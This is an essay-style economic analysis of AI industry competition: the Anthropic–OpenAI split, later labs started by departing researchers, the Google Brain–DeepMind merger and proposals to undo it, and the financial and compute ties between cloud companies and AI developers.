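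But splitting a team can make its members less productive. A hundred researchers working alone would presumably achieve less than the same hundred in one company, so at some point further splitting must reduce their total output. The author also suspects that rivalry speeds up straightforward engineering, such as training a larger model, but makes unexpected discoveries less likely. If so, the effect of a split depends on whether the next advance needs a new idea or just more chips.

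Others argue that competition divides capital, because training is expensive and several companies must share whatever investors are willing to spend. Cheap alternatives also lower the profits any one company can hope for, which gives investors a reason to make smaller, shorter-term investments.

The funding record does little to support this argument. Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, two of Anthropic's first investors, had long paid for AI safety research and might not have put the same money into OpenAI's products. Anthropic then raised $450 million in May 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic raises $450M to build powerful but trustworthy AI systems*, 2023), and had raised $141 billion in total by the time it filed to go public. OpenAI also raised far more after the split than before it. A single company without a close rival might have raised even more than the two did together,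 but Anthropic's founding clearly did not leave OpenAI short of money.

Losing people who led the work on GPT-3 may have slowed OpenAI somewhat. It announced GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months after GPT-2, but did not release GPT-4 until 34 months later. The longer gap is consistent with a slowdown, but GPT-4 also took far more computing power to train, and OpenAI spent about six months testing it after training.

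OpenAI and Anthropic duplicated some of each other's work, since both trained general-purpose language models and turned them into chatbots. But adding Anthropic did not increase the total duplication much, because several other organizations also had large language models. When Dario Amodei listed them in March 2022, he included DeepMind, Google and groups in China, South Korea and Israel.

The companies also tried different approaches and copied those that worked. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and Anthropic released a model with a similar ability five months later. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April. Customers probably got these products sooner than they would have from a single laboratory that had to choose between them, though one with twice the staff might have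 pursued both.

Secrecy, by contrast, slows progress. Anthropic decided not to publish most of its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up the field. The LessWrong question suggests that competition leads developers to stop sharing research sooner, which slows down everyone else.

### Did rivalry bring releases forward?

At first Anthropic tried not to start a race. Dario Amodei said in 2022 that the company should stay reasonably close to the state of the art but not race ahead or build models far larger than other organizations'. Anthropic kept the first Claude for safety research and released it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some people who followed the company thought its policy was never to release the best model, though at least one later employee remembers a much vaguer strategy. Anthropic ended any such restraint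 when it released Claude 3 Opus.

OpenAI seems to have reacted to Claude before anyone outside Anthropic could use it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard rumors in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch their own within weeks, using an existing model, GPT-3.5. The company released it as ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

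This is the clearest evidence that the split changed a release date, though it comes from unnamed employees and doesn't show how much longer OpenAI would otherwise have waited. It also concerns a product rather than a new capability, since GPT-3.5 already existed and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August. Rivalry gave the public an existing model sooner, but there is no sign that it made GPT-4 arrive earlier.

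The indirect effect may have been much larger. ChatGPT's success persuaded investors and large technology companies to spend heavily on AI, and that money paid for the models that followed. If the rumors about Claude brought ChatGPT's release forward by six months, they may have brought the investment boom forward by about as much. But Google and others were also developing chatbots, so the boom might have begun soon anyway.

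### OpenAI without the split

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have fared if Anthropic's founders had stayed, and in 2020 there were too few comparable laboratories to build a synthetic control like the one for Bell. Models improved quickly after 2022 mainly because developers had far more money for chips, so a simple comparison of progress before and after the split would overstate the split's effect. But adjusting for investment could understate it, since the rivalry may have helped cause the increase in investment.

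If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, disputes among the leaders might have slowed everyone down, and some of them would probably have left later for Google or to start their own companies. The people who left had chosen each other and agreed on what to build, whereas a court would be separating colleagues who mostly wanted to keep working together. In this respect, Anthropic's success overstates what a forced breakup would achieve. But Anthropic also needed three years to catch up, while a successor that inherited OpenAI's models would start at the frontier, so in that respect its example understates the effect.

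### Other laboratories founded by leavers

Researchers have kept leaving OpenAI to start companies, but none of the companies founded after Anthropic had matched its success by the end of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving, according to Fortune (2025). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025.

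| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Early 2021 | June 2024 | Early 2025 |
| First funding round | $124 million | $1 billion | About $2 billion |
| First large model | Spring 2022, released in 2023 | None released by spring 2025 | July 2026 |
| Co-founders who have left | None of seven | One of three | At least four |

Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, although it had no product, OODA Loop reports. It had about 20 employees then, according to CTech. Later that year its chief executive, Gross, left for Meta.

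Thinking Machines Lab began with about 16 times as much money as Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports that the company raised close to $2 billion within months of its founding. It released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, which anyone can download, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged Inkling was not the best model available. The company released a second model, Inkling 2 Small, on November 5, according to Sacra.

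Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic have different aims, which limits the comparison. Thinking Machines Lab sells a service that lets customers adapt models to their own tasks, so it does not need the strongest model. Still, it took slightly longer than Anthropic to train its first large model and had much further to go to reach the frontier.

It has also struggled to keep staff. Two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 along with another researcher, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* (2026). Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, announced her departure in July. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had hired her back to work on using AI to improve AI. Nikita Statsenko (2026) reported on the Russian business site rb.ru that about a third of the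 team had left by November, some for Meta.

Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines Lab. In September the company was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the planned round at $5 billion to $6 billion. The company was still preparing the round in November. Anthropic, meanwhile, still had all seven founders when it first filed to go public in June, according to InterCapital.

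Several things make it easy for researchers to leave. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) points out that laboratories are building very similar products and that founders can now sell some of their shares early. Researchers also want access to computing power, which favors the companies that already have the most. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 (LessWrong, *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*) and then to Thinking Machines Lab.

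In a court-ordered breakup, a judge could assign half of a developer's researchers to each successor but could not make them stay. If one successor had more chips or better prospects, researchers would move to it, so an even split might not last. They could also leave for Google or Meta. Each move would interrupt projects at one company but bring useful knowledge to another, which might slow the successors more than the industry as a whole.

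### How scaling policies spread

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence how other companies handled safety, and for a while they seemed to succeed. In March 2023 the company said it planned to commit publicly to not developing models beyond a certain capability level unless it could meet matching safety standards. It published these commitments that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The policy tied safeguards to test results. If a model could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If it could not provide that protection in time, it would pause training or delay the release.

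OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical risk in several areas and barred the release of any model that remained above medium risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That month, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish policies of this kind.

Anthropic was first, but there were other influences. The evaluation group METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. OpenAI might have written something similar even if Anthropic had never existed. Still, the timing suggests that companies can compete on safety as well as capabilities, which is one of the counterarguments in the LessWrong question.

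Competition later weakened the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described Anthropic's original pledge as a promise to stop building if its tools became too powerful to control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause.

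A company that pauses development alone risks losing customers and researchers to rivals that continue, and the risk grows as more rivals get close to catching up. A safety policy can spread among competitors while it puts them at little disadvantage, but it is much less likely to last once it requires one of them to fall behind.

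## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, and proposals to undo it

In April 2023, while some of OpenAI's former researchers were building a competitor, Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had worked separately under its ownership for nine years. The merger resembles a horizontal breakup in reverse. Some people want to undo it or separate DeepMind from Google altogether.

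### Two laboratories with one owner

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Google bought it in 2014. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026), on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, explains that only a handful of companies could provide the money and infrastructure the founders needed.

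Google Brain was part of Google Research, in California. Its researchers produced the transformer, the programming library TensorFlow and distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Hassabis credits Google's laboratories with about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). That share is debatable, but the two laboratories clearly produced a great deal as separate groups under a rich parent company.

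By 2022, however, both labs were training large language models, duplicating work under the same owner. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Jeff Dean, who helped lead Google's AI research, recalls that Brain had several such projects while DeepMind had Chinchilla, a language model, and Flamingo, which also handled images. Brain divided its computing power by quota, so no single project could get most of it. Dean wrote a one-page memo calling it "stupid" to split chips and the best researchers this way.

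### DeepMind's attempt to leave

DeepMind's founders once wanted more separation from Google. Citing Mallaby's book, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Hassabis and co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let the laboratory go, without success.

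The $1 billion pledge would pay for about 13 days of the computing power Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. Renting that much, roughly 1.58 million H100-equivalents, would cost about $28 billion a year at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour. Axios suggests that Google's ownership, which Hassabis once tried to escape, could now be his biggest advantage.

### The merger and its reasons

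ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 led Google to fear for its search business and declare a "code red." On April 20, 2023, Google announced the merger, which Alba and Love (2023) described that day as its latest move to avoid falling behind. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees that one team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Hassabis added that the laboratories needed to work faster and make decisions more simply (*Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023).

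Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first big project was a series of models that could handle text, images and sound. He named the project Gemini, Latin for "twins," after the two laboratories.

Gemini's leaders later described the merger's benefits mainly in terms of scale. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Noam Shazeer argues that one large team is much better than five small ones for building a single very large model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who came from DeepMind, says that how a laboratory organized its teams mattered less when AI research was more academic. Dean acknowledges that the eight-hour time difference between London and California is a drawback.

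### From Gemini to Gemini 4

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger. In *Building for our AI future*, published the following spring, Pichai credited the merger with helping to speed up their development. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own.

The lead did not last. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, then repeatedly missed its release dates. By August, Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That month Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our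 AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would run it and report directly to Pichai.

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, nearly a year after Gemini 3, and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model disappointing, which Google denied. Only selected cybersecurity partners could use Argon at first, but Google opened it to everyone on October 13, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

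### How much to credit to the merger

Pooling compute probably helped. According to Goldstein and Salib, the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. If the two laboratories had equal compute budgets, combining them would double the compute available for one model, which is roughly equivalent to eight months of algorithmic progress. This gain would come only once, and it would be smaller if one laboratory already had most of the chips.

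But Google could have gotten this benefit without a merger, since it owned both laboratories and could have given all the chips to one of them. Hassabis wrote in April 2023 that the leaders had already been coordinating for months, and Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader, dates the project's start to early 2023. The merger may therefore mostly have settled who was in charge.

Google was also spending far more by then. Its parent company, Alphabet, made $91.4 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Two separate laboratories would also have improved quickly with that money, though they might have produced two second-rate models instead of one good one. The main testimony that the merger helped comes from the executives who arranged it, and nobody has estimated how Google would have done without it.

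The merged laboratory led the field in November 2025 and trailed several rivals nine months later, so having one team is not enough to stay ahead. Concentrating on one model also makes a wrong choice more damaging. Three engineers told Nolan that the delays came from giving coding too little priority. With two laboratories, one might have prioritized coding earlier, as Anthropic did.

One of these engineers said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. This sounds like Arrow's replacement effect. But it is one anonymous account, and Google may instead have misjudged what customers would want.

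The merger also did not keep the pooled talent together. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki on researchers and senior engineers. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two for each one who left. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one. A quarter of those who left Google DeepMind in the latest twelve months went to Anthropic.

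Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Shazeer and Vinyals gave their joint interview about Gemini in May 2026, but by the end of August only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and Dean and Vinyals had left to start Discovery Loop, which counted Google among its first investors. Staff attributed the departures to burnout, larger offers elsewhere and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Most of these reasons have little to do with the merger, but some researchers also disliked being moved from open-ended science to Gemini.

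### Why the laboratories stopped publishing

Brain published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Google DeepMind has since become much more careful about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

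At the recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about seven points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied at the top in November 2026, so a rival that waits for the paper could fall behind by more than the gap between the leading companies. Rivals may still work out the method themselves or hire someone who knows it, so the rule delays spillovers more than it prevents them.

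Other developers had also become secretive, some earlier. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. Anthropic had already chosen not to publish most of its capabilities research.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a wider measure, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, including where their training data came from and how much compute they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

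The fall in the average score exaggerates the change, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. The index also measures what companies reveal about their products more than whether they publish useful research, so a developer could score well and still keep its best training method secret.

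Competition explains the new secrecy better than consolidation does. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details a month before Google merged its laboratories, and Meta's transparency score fell without any comparable merger. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its work. But competition does not force every company into secrecy. All eight developers that took part in the index's first two editions, in 2023 and 2024, improved their scores, although competition was already intense. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities.

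The merger may still have made secrecy easier by bringing researchers closer to the product they were supposed to protect. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly building products for Google. Separating DeepMind from Google might not reverse this, because a company that depends on selling its models has even more reason to keep its methods secret. Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, and the best argument that separation would reduce secrecy is that an independent laboratory might loosen those rules to win some scientists back.

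### The case for separating DeepMind

One proposal from the months after the merger was for regulators to review the 2014 purchase and the 2023 merger, and to consider a breakup. According to the proposal, no competition authority examined the purchase, because merger rules are often based on revenue and young AI companies have very little. Its other objections were that the merger reduced competition for researchers and left outside partners with fewer laboratories to work with.

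Supporters can point to precedents for undoing a completed deal. British regulators made Facebook sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and Facebook later spun off Kustomer, a customer-service company about as large as DeepMind was when Google bought it. DeepMind's attempt to leave Google suggests its founders once thought independence would work. The American antitrust rulings against Google, by contrast, concern search and advertising.

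The proposal could mean that a court splits Google DeepMind back into two laboratories and leaves one with Google, which would add a competitor. It could also mean that a court separates the whole laboratory from Google, a vertical breakup that would add no competitor unless Google built a new laboratory. Recreating the old DeepMind would be hard in either case. Its researchers have worked on the same models as Brain's for more than three years, and 13 of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have left. IG Farben's plants were much easier to separate because they had kept their own laboratories and managers.

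### Would an independent DeepMind speed up?

Readers of the proposal disagreed about whether it would speed up or slow down AI development. Some expected an independent laboratory to compete harder because, they argued, it would have to sell whatever it invents, while a laboratory funded by advertising can justify its funding by improving search and phones. Bell Laboratories is a partial precedent, as its long-term research weakened after it lost its protected funding.

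The description of DeepMind as a comfortable laboratory was more accurate before 2023. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up, and Hassabis calls the competition "ferocious." He did say at Davos in 2026 that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions about earning money, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and expecting to lose $14 billion that year. But Google DeepMind is already under competitive pressure, so independence could add less than these readers expected.

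Others saw the proposal as a way to slow AI down, because DeepMind would lose Google's money and chips. This assumes that nobody else would provide them, which was plausible when Hoffman's $1 billion was the best offer, but Anthropic has since raised $141 billion while renting its computing power. Google could also be required to keep renting chips to DeepMind, or might choose to rather than lose a very large customer.

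The terms of the separation would therefore matter more than the separation itself.

| Main source of money after separation | What this assumes | Likely effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as a customer | Google pays for Gemini in its products and keeps supplying chips | Little change in speed, and continued dependence on Google |
| Outside investors | They expect it to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic | Similar or faster progress, with more pressure to sell products |
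| Neither | Google builds its own replacement and investors stay away | Much slower progress and more staff leaving |

Which of these happens could depend on whether the laboratory gets the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users. If it does, it would have customers from the first day. Otherwise it would have to negotiate with Google, which could start training its own models or buy them from Anthropic, in which it already owns shares.

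Even the last case might hardly slow progress at the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still be competing for the lead if Google DeepMind fell behind, provided those two did not ease off or suffer from losing its published research. If the laboratory did find new funding and Google rebuilt a team of its own, the number of frontier developers could eventually rise. Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, though Google would start with far more chips and money.

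Some readers also worried that another competitor would make it harder for developers to agree to slow down, and that companies that had just watched a court break up Google might be afraid even to discuss such an agreement. Others replied that DeepMind and OpenAI would cooperate more easily than Google and Microsoft, whose executives they expected to care less about the risks of AI. This reply works only if the divested laboratory can pay its bills without a parent like Google or investors with the same goals.

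## Separating AI developers from the companies that fund them

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and pays for its research. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but their main suppliers of computing power also own shares in them, sell their models and compete with them. Several antitrust proposals would cut these ties while keeping each research team together. The effect on AI progress would depend mostly on whether the developers could get the same money and chips elsewhere.

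### How the companies are tied together

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

The two companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. Under OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026)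 reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11 percent, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026.

Anthropic has similar ties to three cloud companies. It went public on November 19, 2026, and its final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6 percent and Google's as 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Customers who bought Claude through the cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices, and two of them sell competing models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

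| Cloud company | Developer | Share owned | Agreed cloud purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | $250 billion on top of earlier purchases |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Smaller holding | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 |

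Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's three minimum cloud commitments total $276.2 billion. Anthropic must pay even if it uses less capacity than it reserved. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

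Google is the most integrated of these companies. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs them in its own cloud and trains Gemini on them. It also rents TPUs to Anthropic, so Google's own laboratory and one of its main competitors both need its chips.

Cloud companies that fund AI developers get some of the money back as payment for computing. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, the economist Sumit Sharma (2026) describes a loop in which a cloud company invests in a developer and then records the developer's cloud spending as revenue. The investment can also be credit that works only on the investor's cloud. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloud company gives a developer $10 billion of credit in exchange for shares, and that providing the computing costs the company $6 billion. An outside investor would have to put in the full $10 billion for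 the developer to rent the same capacity. Cloud credit can therefore be a cheap way to fund research, but it ties the developer to one supplier.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Developers do not publish the cost of their latest training runs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. If that trend continued, a comparable run in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion, excluding the many trial runs before the final one.

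Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. Its revenue in those months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so customers more than covered the cost. As recently as the first half of 2025, Zinner reports, compute cost Anthropic about twice its revenue, and investors had to make up the difference.

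Anthropic has therefore kept most of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. Mowshowitz puts the amount still on hand at $131 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion by then. If that figure and the $141 billion cover the same kinds of funding, the two companies supplied about 29 percent of the total.

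The reserves are small compared with what Anthropic has promised to spend. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion. That is about six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic can afford its current computing bill without its partners, but it cannot afford these commitments unless it keeps growing or raises more money.

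Suppliers also fund Anthropic by paying up front for data centers and chips, relying on its promise to rent them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Forcing Amazon and Google to sell their Anthropic shares would leave this arrangement in place, while barring cloud companies from supplying AI developers would end much of it.

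### Could the developers replace their partners?

Anthropic could now replace the money from Amazon and Google fairly easily. It expected to raise $81.3 billion from its public offering, about twice what the two companies had invested beforehand. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, replacing their $41 billion would take new shares worth less than 3 percent of the company. Anthropic gave up a much larger share for the same money when it was younger and investors valued it far lower.

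Anthropic would also lose some future funding that its partners have promised. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion through 2030 if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets, and Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion as new computing capacity becomes available. Google's share purchase alongside the public offering probably reduced the amount it still has to provide by $10 billion, leaving about $25 billion from the two companies.

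Another supplier's terms give a rough idea of what replacing that money would cost. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, borrowing $25 billion would cost about $2.3 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every three weeks in the third quarter. Ordinary lenders might charge more, since Broadcom also profits from supplying the chips.

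A badly managed sale of the partners' existing shares could do more harm. Amazon's and Google's shares were worth about $308 billion at the offering price, nearly four times what Anthropic expected to raise. Selling them all quickly would push down the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. A court could avoid this by allowing several years for the sale, or by having Amazon and Google distribute the shares to their own shareholders. Control of Anthropic would hardly change. Non-voting shares generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the founders' company would keep its majority on most matters.

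Chips are harder to replace than money, though Anthropic found a large new supply in 2026. Between May and October, it signed contracts for up to $120.5 billion of computing from its competitor SpaceXAI. It expected to have all of that capacity by December, at about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as it spent on computing from all its suppliers in an average month of the third quarter. Arranging and receiving the capacity would therefore take about seven months, but only because another company already had the chips and was willing to rent them.

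Computing power bought at short notice is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the second. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less to earn the same revenue. If the higher price explains the whole difference, the short-term capacity cost roughly 50 percent more than usual.

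When nobody has spare chips, a developer may have to wait years for new ones. Anthropic has ordered additional TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to depend less on the cloud companies by leasing equipment for data centers set up for its own use. To end a supply relationship without slowing research, a court would need to let existing contracts run until this new capacity was ready.

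A ban on investments by cloud companies would probably hurt new developers the most, because they have little revenue and cannot yet raise tens of billions of dollars from the public. Korinek and Vipra list several smaller developers that large technology companies have funded, including Mistral, backed by Microsoft, and Cohere, whose investors included Nvidia and Oracle. Without such investments, the developers now at the frontier might keep advancing at about the same speed while fewer new companies caught up with them.

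If a court separated Google DeepMind from Google's cloud and chips, the laboratory would have to pay market prices for computing. If an hour on a chip costs Google $1 to provide and outside customers pay $1.50, a separate laboratory with the same budget could buy only two-thirds as much. The actual disadvantage might be smaller because, when chips are scarce, Google already gives up the market price on each chip that Google DeepMind uses and that it could otherwise rent to Anthropic. Chips that the laboratory could no longer afford would go to whichever developer paid more, and the total used for AI research might not change much.

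### Would separation increase competition?

Sharma expects that unwinding the companies' shareholdings would increase innovation. A company that owns part of a competitor gains less from beating it. For every dollar of profit Google takes from Anthropic, Google loses about 13 cents on its Anthropic shares. Microsoft loses about 27 cents for every dollar it takes from OpenAI, if it still owns as much as it did in October 2025. Selling the shares would give both companies a somewhat stronger reason to compete. But they already keep most of the gain from beating their partners, so separation is unlikely to change their behavior as much as opening Bell's local telephone networks changed its rivals' prospects.

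Cloud companies can also limit how much computing power they supply to competitors. Anthropic warns investors that its partners may prioritize their own computing needs, or those of other AI developers they have invested in, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Google would still have these incentives if it sold its Anthropic shares, because it would still own both Gemini and the chips. Only separating cloud computing from model development would remove them.

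Sharma cites documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, Azure. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but feared the company would "ditch Azure for AWS," Amazon's cloud business, and give competitors a major innovation. This supports Sharma's argument that partnerships can protect established companies. It also suggests that a cloud company may fund research that ordinary investors would consider too risky, because it fears a competitor will fund it instead.

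Sharma also wants antitrust enforcement to deflate what he considers an AI investment bubble. He argues that shareholdings could spread one company's failure to the others, and that separation would leave losses with the companies that took the risks. But developers would have less money for chips if investors became more cautious.

Korinek and Vipra worry about dominance for a different reason. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving another customer costs comparatively little. A developer can spread the training cost over all its customers and adapt one model to many uses. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose customers pay the industry $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $15 billion a year. Four developers can cover their costs. If the $60 billion doubles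 and the $15 billion triples, only two can.

Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly," but they do not predict that a monopoly will result. Better models also attract more customers, and they say it is unclear whether costs or profits will grow faster. When they wrote in 2024, prices were so low that developers barely covered the cost of serving customers, and 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Musk's xAI had released one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. They take this as evidence that a new company could reach the frontier if someone was willing to fund it.

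Rising costs pushed some smaller developers into deals with large technology companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid Inflection $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" because the large company gets the people and technology without buying the business. A rule against owning shares would not prevent such deals, and if it made independent funding harder to find, it might encourage more of them.

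Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that could favor the leader. A developer with better internal models can use them to do research faster and improve its next models sooner. If this effect becomes strong, even a short interruption in funding or chip supply could permanently knock a developer out of the frontier. Such an interruption would matter less if discoveries continued to spread quickly to other companies.

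The law professor Jonathan Barnett opposes early antitrust action in generative AI. He sees heavy investment and many new companies in the industry, and warns that a mistaken intervention could discourage the partnerships that help newcomers compete. Anthropic fits this argument, since it used large companies' money and chips to catch up with OpenAI. But waiting is also risky, because courts take years to act after the harm becomes clear.

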